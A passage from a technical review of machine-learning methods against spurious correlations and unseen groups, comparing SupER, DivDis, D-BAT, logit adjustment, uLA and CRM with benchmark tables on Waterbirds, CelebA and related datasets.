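| Learning rate | 47.5% | 0.69 |
| Batch size | 46.2% | 0.53 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 46.1% | 0.85 |
| ASAM | 34.1% | 0.77 |

The L1 penalty produced the most prunable networks, but they were no more accurate than those trained with the L2 penalty. ASAM also produced prunable networks, though never very accurate ones, and changing the batch size gave high accuracy without much prunability. Each row of the table gives the highest accuracy and the highest prunability, which may come from different settings. The table therefore cannot show how closely the two move together, but it does show that either can be high without the other.

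As the learning rate rose, accuracy and prunability improved before activity became sparser. This order also suggests that sparse activity is a by-product, and Barsbey and colleagues conclude that it is a downstream effect of large learning rates. In another experiment, they averaged the weights of several networks and got a model in which robustness and compressibility did not occur together.

They explain the robustness as a hidden form of reweighting. Networks learn the spurious feature first, and large steps quickly make their scores more extreme. The network is then confidently wrong about examples that break the correlation, so those examples come to dominate the loss. In a batch with nine examples that fit the correlation and one that breaks it, the exception contributes about 65% of the total loss if the scores of the two classes differ by 2, and 99.6% if they differ by 6. Across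 datasets, accuracy was higher when the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training was higher.

This mechanism needs exceptions in the training data, so it cannot help with an unseen group. When there are exceptions, the effect can be very large. On images of two digits side by side, changing the learning rate alone raised a ResNet-50's score from 42.0% to 95.7%.

### Separation with outside knowledge

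If the training data cannot show which feature is core, that information has to come from elsewhere. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes it from the meaning of the label. When every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land, only the word "bird" shows that the task is to classify birds, not backgrounds. The paper calls the broader category, here "bird", the superclass.

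Their method, SupER, uses the word in four steps:

1. CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, produces a map of the regions in each image that match the prompt "a bird".
2. SupER encodes the image with a β-VAE, an encoder and decoder trained with a penalty that favours independent coordinates, and splits the coordinates into two sets.
3. Each set has its own head, and both heads learn the labels. A further penalty pushes one head to rely on the regions in CLIP's map and the other to rely on the rest of the image.
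4. After training, SupER uses only the head for the bird regions.

An L2 penalty spreads that head's weight over many features, the opposite of a sparsity penalty's effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues justify the L2 penalty with a theorem about two strongly correlated features in a linear model. A learner that knows which feature determines the label should use only that one. Otherwise, using both gives the lowest worst-case error, provided there is enough data or signal. Using both still leads to an error proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features in training. That factor is about 10 when ρ is 0.95 and about 50 when ρ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

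The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the last column, the two mismatched groups are completely absent from training.

| Training | 95% of backgrounds match | All backgrounds match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary training, backgrounds removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

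SupER does slightly worse than the methods with group labels when every group has training examples, but far better when two groups have none. It comes within 3.3 points of a network given only images without backgrounds. DivDis reached a similar 82.4% in Lee and colleagues' version of this test, but it used unlabelled images of the missing groups and a few labels to choose a head. SupER used neither and relied on CLIP.

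Liu, Liu and colleagues write that sparsity-based methods and diverse classifiers become less effective when test groups are missing from training, but their main comparison includes neither. Their ablations suggest that separation needs guidance. On a dataset of dogs, pushing the β-VAE harder towards independent coordinates first improved worst-group accuracy and then reduced it. Across six other sets of dog images, replacing the prompt "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, so the method depends on choosing the right word.

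The guidance is also spatial. It can separate a bird from the water behind it, but not a square's shape from its colour, because the shape and colour occupy the same part of the image.

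## Does training for disagreement find the right feature?

DivDis and D-BAT learn about missing groups from unlabelled examples, so unlike SupER, they do not need a word for the core feature. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Harold Benoit and colleagues test how far the two methods can rely on these examples. They score each method by its best classifier, as if someone had chosen it perfectly, so their results concern only whether training finds the right feature.

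### The mix of unlabelled data

Suppose one head classifies by colour and the other by shape, the pair that both methods are meant to find. DivDis penalises the mutual information between the heads' answers, and D-BAT penalises agreement. The table gives the values for this pair. The last column assumes each head assigns 99% probability to its answer.

| Unlabelled objects | Mutual information | Disagreement | D-BAT's average penalty |
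|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, equally common | 0 | 50% | 1.97 |
| Only blue squares and red circles | 0.69 | 100% | 0.02 |
| Only red squares and blue circles | 0.69 | 0% | 3.92 |

If a share m of the unlabelled objects is mismatched, and squares and circles are equally common within each part, the mutual information is

log 2 + m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m).

This is zero only when m is one half, whereas D-BAT's penalty is lowest when m is 1. At other values of m, a wrong pair of heads can have a lower penalty than the correct pair.

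Benoit and colleagues prove a result for a simple case in which the inputs are points in a square and the label depends on whether a point lies left or right of the centre. The training points lie only in the upper left and lower right, so height predicts the label as well as horizontal position does. The first classifier uses height, and the second can be any straight line through the centre.

If the unlabelled points all come from the two new quarters, D-BAT's second classifier learns the correct left–right rule. DivDis's second classifier must disagree with the first on half of these points, so its boundary is diagonal and it gets half of them wrong. If the unlabelled points cover all four quarters equally, DivDis learns the correct rule. With a strong enough penalty, D-BAT's second classifier is then the exact reverse of the first, so it gets every training point wrong.

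DivDis improves gradually between these two mixes. Its second classifier has to fit the familiar points, so it disagrees with the first only on the new ones. If the new points make up a share m of the unlabelled data, the second classifier gets 1/(2m) of them right, or two thirds when m is 75%.

The same pattern appeared on images that pair a digit with a photograph. Moving away from a method's best mix cost up to 30 points of accuracy, and choosing the best penalty strength separately for each mix did not remove the pattern. On CelebA, Benoit and colleagues removed blond men and dark-haired women from the training set and varied their share of the unlabelled images. They used a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after the other, as D-BAT does. The table gives average test accuracy:

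| Share of mismatched people in the unlabelled images | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the predicted mix, but lost less than two points when trained on the other method's favoured mix. Each lost at least eight when the mismatched people were left out altogether. On this dataset, including the new groups mattered much more than including them in the ideal share.

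Daniels and colleagues found the same two best mixes when they averaged results over six image and text datasets. Their own method, ACE, had a similar weakness. The version that assumed at least 50% mismatched examples did badly when there were fewer, and the version that assumed at least 10% lost accuracy as the share of mismatched examples rose.

They also show that DivDis's best mix depends on how common each label is. Suppose 10% of objects are squares and 10% are red. If shape and colour are independent, 18% of objects are mismatched (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the correct pair has no mutual information at that mix. In their version of CelebA, dark-haired women outnumber blond men by 49 to 1. This imbalance keeps the correct pair's mutual information low even when nearly everyone is mismatched, which may help explain why DivDis lost so little at 100% in the table.

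### Unlabelled data without the new groups

When the unlabelled data contain only red squares and blue circles, neither penalty favours learning shape. Any head that fits the training labels outputs 1 for every red square and 0 for every blue circle. Two colour heads therefore have a mutual information of 0.69 and never disagree, and the same is true of a colour head and a shape head. More unlabelled data of the same kind would not change this.

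A head can still lower the penalty, either by giving wrong answers on familiar objects or by using an accidental difference between the labelled and unlabelled images, such as the camera. Neither way helps. Choosing a head afterwards also fails. Even if one head used shape, the heads would agree on every available object, so labelling any of these objects would not distinguish the heads.

The unlabelled data can come from a different distribution than the test data. The proof by Pagliardini and colleagues requires "counterfactual correlations", meaning that the features must occur in combinations that the training data lack. This is why D-BAT could learn to tell coats from dresses with unlabelled images of other clothes. But if red things are square and blue things are round in every available image, DivDis and D-BAT cannot separate colour from shape.

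Comparing the classifiers' responses to the input avoids this requirement but has not been a reliable substitute. When Lee and colleagues implemented Teney and colleagues' method for Waterbirds without the mismatched birds, its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis, which used unlabelled images.

### Different rules and right rules

Even with ideal unlabelled data, there may be many rules that differ from one another and are all wrong. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for suitable N, there are 2N − 1 ways to label N unlabelled examples such that any two labellings agree on at most half of the examples and none is correct on more than half.

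For example, with one blue square and one red circle, N is 2, so the theorem guarantees three wrong rules: "red", "square or red" and "square and red". The first misclassifies both objects, and the other two misclassify one each. No two of these rules agree on more than one object, so a learner could find all three and still not have the correct rule, "square".

The theorem shows that such sets exist, but not that training finds them. Its condition is also looser than D-BAT's aim. If the first classifier uses colour, complete disagreement on these two objects leaves only the shape rule. But with more features and less convenient data, something other than the penalty has to prevent training from learning the wrong rules.

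Neural networks learn some rules more readily than others. Benoit and colleagues measure this tendency with an agreement score. They take a classifier's labels for a set of images, train two new networks on those labels from different random starting points, and count how often the two networks agree on other images. If the labels follow a rule that this kind of network learns readily, both networks tend to learn it and the score is high.

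They applied the test to Waterbirds and to small photographs in ten classes, which they sorted into two sets of five. None of the networks was pretrained.

| Source of the labels | Photographs: agreement | Photographs: accuracy | Waterbirds: agreement | Waterbirds: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random outside the training set | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
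| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The classifiers from D-BAT and DivDis had agreement scores close to or above those of the true labels, so the pressure to disagree had not made their answers arbitrary, which the theorem suggests could happen. But they did little better than chance on the photographs and very badly on the worst group of Waterbirds. They had learned other rules that suit the network, and such rules can have agreement scores as high as the right one.

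Pretraining on ImageNet changed which rules the networks learned. Agreement on Waterbirds stayed high, at 0.86 for both methods, while worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis. Much of the methods' success on Waterbirds therefore depends on starting with a network that already has useful features for recognising birds.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of network design and pretraining. They used Waterbirds with the mismatched birds removed from the training set, and OfficeHome, where they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The table shows five of the ten combinations. MoCo-v2 and MAE are methods for pretraining a network on ImageNet pictures without labels, and a vision transformer is an image network built on the Transformer design.

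| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, worst group: ordinary training / D-BAT / DivDis | OfficeHome, new style: ordinary training / D-BAT / DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% / 15.0% / 25.0% | 10.4% / 9.5% / 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% / 67.7% / 70.5% | 58.3% / 58.2% / 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% / 36.1% / 49.4% | 25.2% / 27.1% / 28.3% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% / 57.2% / 22.7% | 75.9% / 79.2% / 70.7% |
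| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9% / 55.5% / 38.9% | 61.2% / 61.9% / 47.9% |

D-BAT scored about 10 points lower on Waterbirds and 17 lower on OfficeHome with the second-best combination than with the best. DivDis scored about 21 and 15 points lower. No combination was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy predicted performance poorly. The transformer with MAE pretraining had the highest ImageNet accuracy after further training but did not come first for either method on either dataset.

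On OfficeHome, the choice of network matters about as much without diversification as with it. Ordinary training also drops nearly 15 points from its best combination to its second-best, and D-BAT improves on ordinary training by at most 3.3 points in the table. The test style is an attribute value missing from the labelled data, so this is weak support for diversification on that kind of unseen group.

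The Waterbirds results are stronger evidence that the methods themselves are sensitive to the network. Ordinary training did about equally well with the ResNet and the vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet labels, but DivDis raised the ResNet's score by 40 points and lowered the transformer's by 10. A practitioner could not have predicted this from the two networks' scores before diversification.

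The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. To show this, Benoit and colleagues returned to the photographs in two sets of five classes. They found one spurious rule that a plain fully connected network learns easily and another that a ResNet-18 learns easily. In the training images, both rules always gave the right label. In each set of unlabelled images, one rule was always wrong and the other was right half of the time. The table gives D-BAT's test accuracy:

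| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet's rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT works best when its first classifier is wrong on every unlabelled example. When two networks learned different rules first, the unlabelled images that were ideal for one were unhelpful for the other. The effect was weaker between a vision transformer and a ResNet-18.

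Benoit and colleagues designed these images to make the networks fail, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary datasets. They also tested only D-BAT this way. Still, the experiment shows that a user can't tell whether a set of unlabelled images has a good mix without knowing which spurious feature the first classifier will learn.

### More than two classifiers

Training more classifiers brought little or no improvement when Benoit and colleagues tried it with the second-best network for each method and dataset, although an extra classifier could in principle find the feature that the others missed. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second classifier reached 57.1% on the worst group, and the third, fourth and fifth each reached about 45%. With DivDis, going from two heads to five changed the best head's score from 49.4% to 48.4%. On OfficeHome, the scores changed by less than three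 points.

DivDis got worse with more heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect this is because the penalty is averaged over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so each pair has very little effect on the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

These results show that extra classifiers do not make up for a poor choice of network. But Waterbirds has only one dominant spurious feature, so two classifiers may not be enough on other datasets. The four-part collages need at least four classifiers to cover every part, and Teney and colleagues got better results on them with 96 models than with 8. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each classifier a different design and pretraining, which might add more variety than extra copies of one network.

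### What supporters can reply

Lee and colleagues describe unlabelled data and a few labels as a "modest cost". Hospitals, for example, produce far more images than anyone has time to label. On Camelyon17, DivDis used about 600,000 unlabelled images that nobody had arranged into a convenient mix. It reached 90.4% accuracy, while five other methods that also use unlabelled images reached 67.7% to 86.7%. A method can therefore do well without the ideal mix, provided the unlabelled images contain the relevant variation.

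Unlabelled data can also arrive while a classifier is in use. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compares ways to keep several versions of a network different while they adapt to unlabelled test images. A gradient-based strategy had the highest average accuracy on coloured digits, Waterbirds, and two sets of images in unfamiliar styles, but we can't tell from the average whether it helped the worst group. In principle, this approach could respond to a combination absent from the original training data, though the first such examples would arrive before the network had adapted to them.

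Supporters can also point out that pretrained networks keep improving. The gains from ImageNet pretraining on Waterbirds support this, although the MAE results show that higher ImageNet accuracy does not always make a network a better starting point. Average results on new data can also be misleading. Across many networks, higher accuracy on familiar data usually goes with higher accuracy on shifted data, which people often take as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that a search within widely used test sets found coherent subsets where this relationship does not hold.

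A few labels can be enough to choose between a shape head and a colour head, but only if training has produced a shape head. When DivDis used the vision transformer with ImageNet labels, its best head reached only 22.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so choosing between its heads would not have given a good classifier, however many labels were available.

Users also need a way to set the penalty strengths. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution was a good guide on the usual version of Waterbirds. When Daniels and colleagues made the spurious correlation perfect, the loss on such data was roughly uncorrelated with DivDis's test error, as expected when a classifier that uses only colour already fits that data perfectly. They could tune DivDis better with its total loss, which includes the unlabelled examples, but this worked well only when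 the mix of those examples was close to the one DivDis assumes.

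## Groups that combine known attributes in new ways

DivDis and D-BAT depend on unlabelled examples of the missing groups, which are sometimes unavailable. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) point out that no realistic dataset can cover every combination of attributes, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million combinations. It is more realistic to expect the training data to contain every colour and every shape, but not every pairing of the two.

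### Why reweighting fails

A group pairs a label y with an attribute value z. If a classifier should do equally well on every group, training should minimise the unweighted average of the groups' losses. Reweighting corrects for the groups' unequal shares p(y, z) of the training data by multiplying each example's loss by 1/p(y, z). In Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images and waterbirds on land 1.2%, so their weights are about 1.4 and 86.

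Without the 56 waterbirds on land, p(y, z) is zero for that group and the weight is undefined. Substituting a very large number would not help, because the group would have no images whose loss it could multiply. Group DRO has the same problem.

### Photographs of a robot arm

Tsirigotis and colleagues built a test for this case, called sMPI3D, from photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The objects come in six shapes and six colours, which make 36 pairs, and the task is to name the shape. In training, each shape appears in only some of the colours, although every shape and every colour is equally common overall. The test images cover all 36 pairs equally. The table gives average accuracy over five random choices of the missing pairs. Logit correction is an earlier method that trains two networks together and uses one to correct the other's reliance on the spurious feature.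 The last row is Tsirigotis and colleagues' method.

| Colours per shape in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a familiar pair | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
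| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

Apart from uLA, only logit correction with five colours per shape clearly improves on ordinary training. Most of the other scores are close to the share of familiar pairs, as if the networks got those right and nearly everything else wrong. That is worse than recognising every familiar pair and guessing among the six shapes for the rest, which would score 44.4% with two colours per shape, compared with 31.9% for ordinary training.

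The networks cannot have relied on colour alone, because each colour appears with at least two shapes in the training images. They probably learned to recognise shapes and to use colour to rule some out. If no training image shows a blue cube, a network can lower its loss by never answering "cube" for a blue object. Better tuning was very unlikely to reveal this mistake, because the validation images lacked the same colour-shape pairs as the training images.

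### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment tries to stop a network from learning such rules. A network gives each label a score, or logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Let h(x)_y be the score of label y for image x. During training, the adjusted model is

p(y | x, z) ∝ exp(h(x)_y + log p(y | z)),

where p(y | z) is how often label y occurs with attribute value z in the training data. When the classifier is in use, it drops the added term and relies on h alone.

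Suppose 95% of the red objects in training are squares and the rest are circles. For a red object, the adjustment adds −0.05 to the score for "square" and −3.00 to the score for "circle". If the network's own scores are equal, the adjusted model already gives "square" a probability of 95%. Learning that red objects tend to be squares therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and the network can reduce it further only by using something other than colour.

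When a pair is missing, p(y | z) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. This term alone makes the adjusted model rule out "cube" for every blue object, so training on blue images no longer lowers the network's own score for "cube". The network can then apply what it learned about cubes of other colours to blue ones. This requires that the evidence an image gives about the label, beyond what the attribute already gives, does not depend on the attribute's value, an assumption Tsirigotis and colleagues state explicitly.

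The adjustment cannot help if the training data contain only red squares and blue circles. Colour then predicts every label, so the adjusted loss is zero from the start and the network learns nothing.

### Logit adjustment without attribute labels

The formula needs to know z for every training image. Tsirigotis and colleagues' method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), replaces it with an estimate:

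1. Train a network on the images without any labels, so that two altered versions of the same image get similar encodings and different images get different ones. This is a form of self-supervised learning.
2. Freeze this network and fit a linear head that predicts the label. So simple a classifier is likely to follow the spurious feature and get the exceptions wrong, so its prediction b can stand in for the attribute.
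3. Estimate p(y | b) by comparing the head's predictions with the true labels.
4. Starting from the self-supervised network, train a second classifier with η log p(y | b) added to its scores, where η sets the strength of the adjustment.
5. Choose the settings that give the best accuracy averaged over all pairs of a true label and a prediction b.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, where every group has training examples, uLA reached 86.1% and 86.5% on the worst group, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. On sMPI3D, its scores imply that it got at least 39% of the unfamiliar pairs right with two colours per shape and at least 88% with five.

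uLA's estimate of colour probably contributed little to its result on sMPI3D. Tsirigotis and colleagues found a large gap between uLA and a version that used the true colours, and they attribute the improvement to the self-supervised pretraining. With three colours per shape, a linear head on the self-supervised features predicted the right shape in 98.2% of images with familiar pairs. Colour alone would give the right shape only a third of the time, so the head's predictions were a poor estimate of colour. A head of this kind, without any adjustment, scored 66.1% on the full test set, well above the 47.7% for ordinary training. The other methods in the table did not have this pretraining, so the comparison favours uLA.

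### One energy term per attribute

Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), the method of Mahajan and colleagues, starts from a more explicit assumption about how a label y and an attribute a combine to produce an image x:

p(x | y, a) = exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Z(y, a).

The energy E₁ is low when the image fits the label, and the energy E₂ is low when it fits the attribute. Z is a constant for each group that makes the probabilities add up to one. An image is likely for the group "waterbird on land" if it fits both "waterbird" and "land", and neither energy depends on the combination of the two.

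The smallest case has two labels and two attribute values, with (1, 1) missing from training. Each pair can be written as four numbers, two to mark the label and two to mark the attribute:

| Pair | Label 0 | Label 1 | Attribute 0 | Attribute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the rows for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and subtracting the row for (0, 0) gives the row for (1, 1). Because the energies add, the same calculation gives the total energy for (1, 1). If an image has a total energy of 4 for (1, 0), 3 for (0, 1) and 5 for (0, 0), its total energy for the unseen pair (1, 1) is 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

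Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round clouds of points centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and leave the last cloud out of training. Adding the second and third centres and subtracting the first gives the correct centre for the missing cloud: (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1). An ordinary classifier trained on the other three clouds assigns points near (−1, −1) to one of the neighbouring clouds.

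### The correction at test time

Learning p(x | y, a) for whole images would be very hard, so CRM trains a classifier instead. Write g for a group and E(x, g) for the sum of its two energies. The classifier predicts the label and the attribute together, giving each group seen in training a probability proportional to

exp(−E(x, g) + log p(g) − B(g)),

where p(g) is the group's share of the training data and B(g) is a learned offset that takes the place of log Z. When the classifier is in use, CRM includes the unseen groups, replaces p(g) with equal shares for all groups, and replaces B(g) with

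B*(g) = log of the average, over training images x, of exp(−E(x, g)) / Σ exp(−E(x, g′) + log p(g′) − B(g′)),

where the sum runs over the groups g′ seen in training. To get the probability of "waterbird", CRM adds up the probabilities of waterbirds on land and on water.

An unseen group needs a new offset because training never sets B for it. Z is a total over all possible images, but only training images are available, and some kinds occur more often than others. The sum in the denominator is proportional to how common an image is in training, so dividing by it corrects for the uneven frequencies. The calculation therefore reweights the training images to estimate one constant for a group with no training images. It relies on the theory's assumption that every image has a nonzero probability under every group.

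When Mahajan and colleagues skipped this step and kept the learned offsets, average worst-group accuracy with one group missing fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA.

### Which missing pairs are within reach

Mahajan and colleagues prove exactly which unseen groups CRM can handle if the energies add and the classifier fits the training distribution perfectly. With two attributes, such as shape and colour, two training pairs are in the same block if they share a shape or a colour, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. CRM can handle every combination of the shapes and colours within one block, and no other combinations.

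Suppose the training data contain red squares, blue squares, red circles and green triangles. The first three kinds form a block because they are linked by shared colours and shapes, so a model can generalise to blue circles. It cannot generalise to green squares, because green triangles share neither shape nor colour with the rest.

If the training data contain only red squares and blue circles, the two groups form separate blocks, and CRM cannot extrapolate to red circles or blue squares. The proof is that adding any function of the image to the energy for "square" and subtracting it from the energy for "red" leaves the total for red squares unchanged. The fit to the training data therefore stays the same, but the total for blue squares can be anything. SupER, the method of Liu and colleagues, did well on Waterbirds with both mismatched groups missing, but it used outside information from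 CLIP and the word "bird".

When the pairs are connected, 2d − 1 well-chosen ones are enough to extrapolate to the whole grid of d shapes and d colours, for example one shape in every colour and one colour in every shape. For six of each, that is 11 of the 36 pairs. The robot arm data always form a single block when each shape has at least four colours, because two separate blocks would need at least eight colours between them. Ordinary training still scored only 71.9% with four colours, so it can fail to use the information in the training pairs even when there is enough for CRM's kind of reasoning.

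For m attributes with d values each, about 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) randomly drawn combinations are enough with probability at least 1 − 1/c. Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and about 1,660 draws are enough with probability at least 90%.

### Results with a group removed

Standard benchmarks include every group in training, so Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation sets, then tested on every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of missing group. Logit adjustment here uses the true attribute labels. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. NICO++ has images of 60 kinds of object in six settings, and 23 of its 360 groups were already missing from training.

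| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit correction | Logit adjustment | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 33.0% | 40.3% |

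CRM has the highest score on every dataset, but its leads on Waterbirds and NICO++ are about the size of the random variation between runs. Its main advantage is a smaller drop in score when a group is removed. With all groups present, group DRO did slightly better than CRM on Waterbirds, at 87.3% against 86.0%. Removing a group lowered group DRO's score by 45 points and CRM's by about 7.

These averages combine very different results for different missing groups. When blond women were missing from the CelebA training data, the only blond people left were the few blond men. Worst-group accuracy was then 4.0% for ordinary training, 21.0% for logit correction and 73.3% for CRM. When dark-haired men were missing instead, ordinary training did slightly better than CRM, at 86.7% against 85.0%. In a version of CelebA with five attributes, CRM's lead over the next best method grew from 14 to 28.9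 points.

CRM needs attribute labels for all its training images, so someone must know in advance which attributes matter. Mahajan and colleagues call the need for labels a key limitation and propose inferring them with another method, but uLA's trouble with colour on the robot arm data suggests that this will be difficult when pairs are missing.

Logit adjustment and CRM both reflect the view that predicting an unseen combination requires an assumption about how attributes combine. That assumption can be wrong: if only blue squares were shiny, no amount of data on familiar pairs such as red squares and blue circles would reveal it.

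### Sparsity and diversification on missing pairs

Neither set of experiments included a sparsity or diversification method. Group DRO and *Just Train Twice* reweight examples, while logit correction, logit adjustment, uLA and CRM adjust scores. Mahajan and colleagues also tested IRM, Mixup and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. On every dataset, all three did worse on average than CRM. Logit correction trains two networks but does not reward them for differing.

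In theory, sparsity should do well when blue squares are the only missing pair, because it favours the rule "square" over "square and red". This requires shape and colour to be separate features from the start. No one seems to have published a test of a sparsity penalty on the robot arm data or on Mahajan and colleagues' versions of the benchmarks. Studies of disentanglement provide only indirect evidence, since many score reconstructed images.

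The most direct test of a sparse method uses simulated data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study how to recover concepts from a network's internal activity when there are more concepts than units but only a few concepts are present at a time. In their smallest example, training inputs contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and test inputs contain concepts 1 and 3. A classifier for concept 1 can do well in training by tracking concept 2 but then fail on the test inputs.

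They model the activity as y = Wz, where z contains the strengths of the concepts and each column of W, called the dictionary, is the direction of one concept. Sparse coding looks for the code h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder instead trains an encoder to produce the code in one step, and learns its own dictionary along the way.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. With a dictionary learned from data, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activity, but did worse than that classifier when there were many more concepts. Sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform the linear classifier for any number of concepts. Replacing their encoder with sparse coding did not help much, because the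 directions they had learned were wrong.

Sparsity can therefore handle new combinations once the right features are known, but learning those features is harder. The simulated data also suit methods that assume sparse activity unusually well, because most concepts are absent from any one input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran their methods on real language models, but only on familiar kinds of data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

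DivDis and D-BAT have had more tests with pairs missing from the labelled training data, but the unlabelled data nearly always included those pairs, as it did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. In those tests, *Just Train Twice* and group DRO did no better than chance on the digit-and-photograph images when the digit always matched the label, but they caught up with DivDis as the training set included more mismatched pairs. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) likewise describes DivDis and D-BAT as designed for training sets without minority groups, and as weaker than other methods when the training set contains some minority examples.

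A few experiments kept the missing pairs out of the unlabelled data too. In the CelebA test from *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, this lowered both methods' average accuracy by at least eight points. When Pagliardini and colleagues used unlabelled images of other classes, D-BAT still worked well on clothing but lost most of its gain on photographs. Those unlabelled images still broke the link between the digit and the rest of the picture, so D-BAT had unfamiliar combinations to learn from.

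## Groups with attributes never seen in training

CRM can estimate the energy of a blue square because it learned an energy for "blue" from other blue objects in the training data. If no training object is green, CRM has no energy for "green" and cannot derive one by adding and subtracting the energies it learned.

A green square can be easier to classify than a blue one. Suppose a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles adds 1 to its score for a square and 1 for a red object, subtracts 1 for a circle and 1 for a blue object, and answers 1 if the total is positive. A blue square scores 0, because its colour cancels out its shape. A green square scores 1. The feature "green" was always 0 in training, so its weight had no effect on the training loss, and even a weak penalty on the weights would drive it to zero. Shape then decides the answer, unless the classifier ignores shape and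 has to guess.

Photographs do not have a separate feature for each colour, so a network's response to green pixels depends on how it extrapolates from the colours in its training data. It might treat a green object as nearly blue. A network that relies on shape alone avoids this problem.

However, even a network that ignores all irrelevant features can misclassify new subtypes. Suppose label 1 means that an object has four sides, and every four-sided object in the training data is a square. The rules "has four sides" and "has four right angles" then both fit the data, but they give different labels to a kite, which has four sides but not four right angles. To classify the kite correctly, the network must use the number of sides, a core feature that it did not need to learn to fit the training data.

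Sparsity can't be used to choose between these rules, or between shape and colour, because each rule uses one feature. Getting two heads to learn different rules would require unlabelled kites or similar examples.

### Twenty methods on three kinds of novelty

Yang and colleagues ran the largest comparison that covers groups with attributes never seen in training. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then used the best one to retrain from three random starting points.

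One of their experiments asked which part of a network benefits from rebalanced data. They trained the representation and the head separately, each either in the ordinary way or on data that they had balanced by group (or by class, if the groups were unknown). The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary training, in points, averaged over the datasets in which each kind of shift dominates:

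| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Head | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The gains of 8.1 and 11.9 points are consistent with the case for last-layer retraining. Yang and colleagues conclude from the other columns that the features from ordinary training are good enough only for certain shifts. For attribute generalisation, the figures do not show whether those features are good enough, because balancing the representation's training did not help either.

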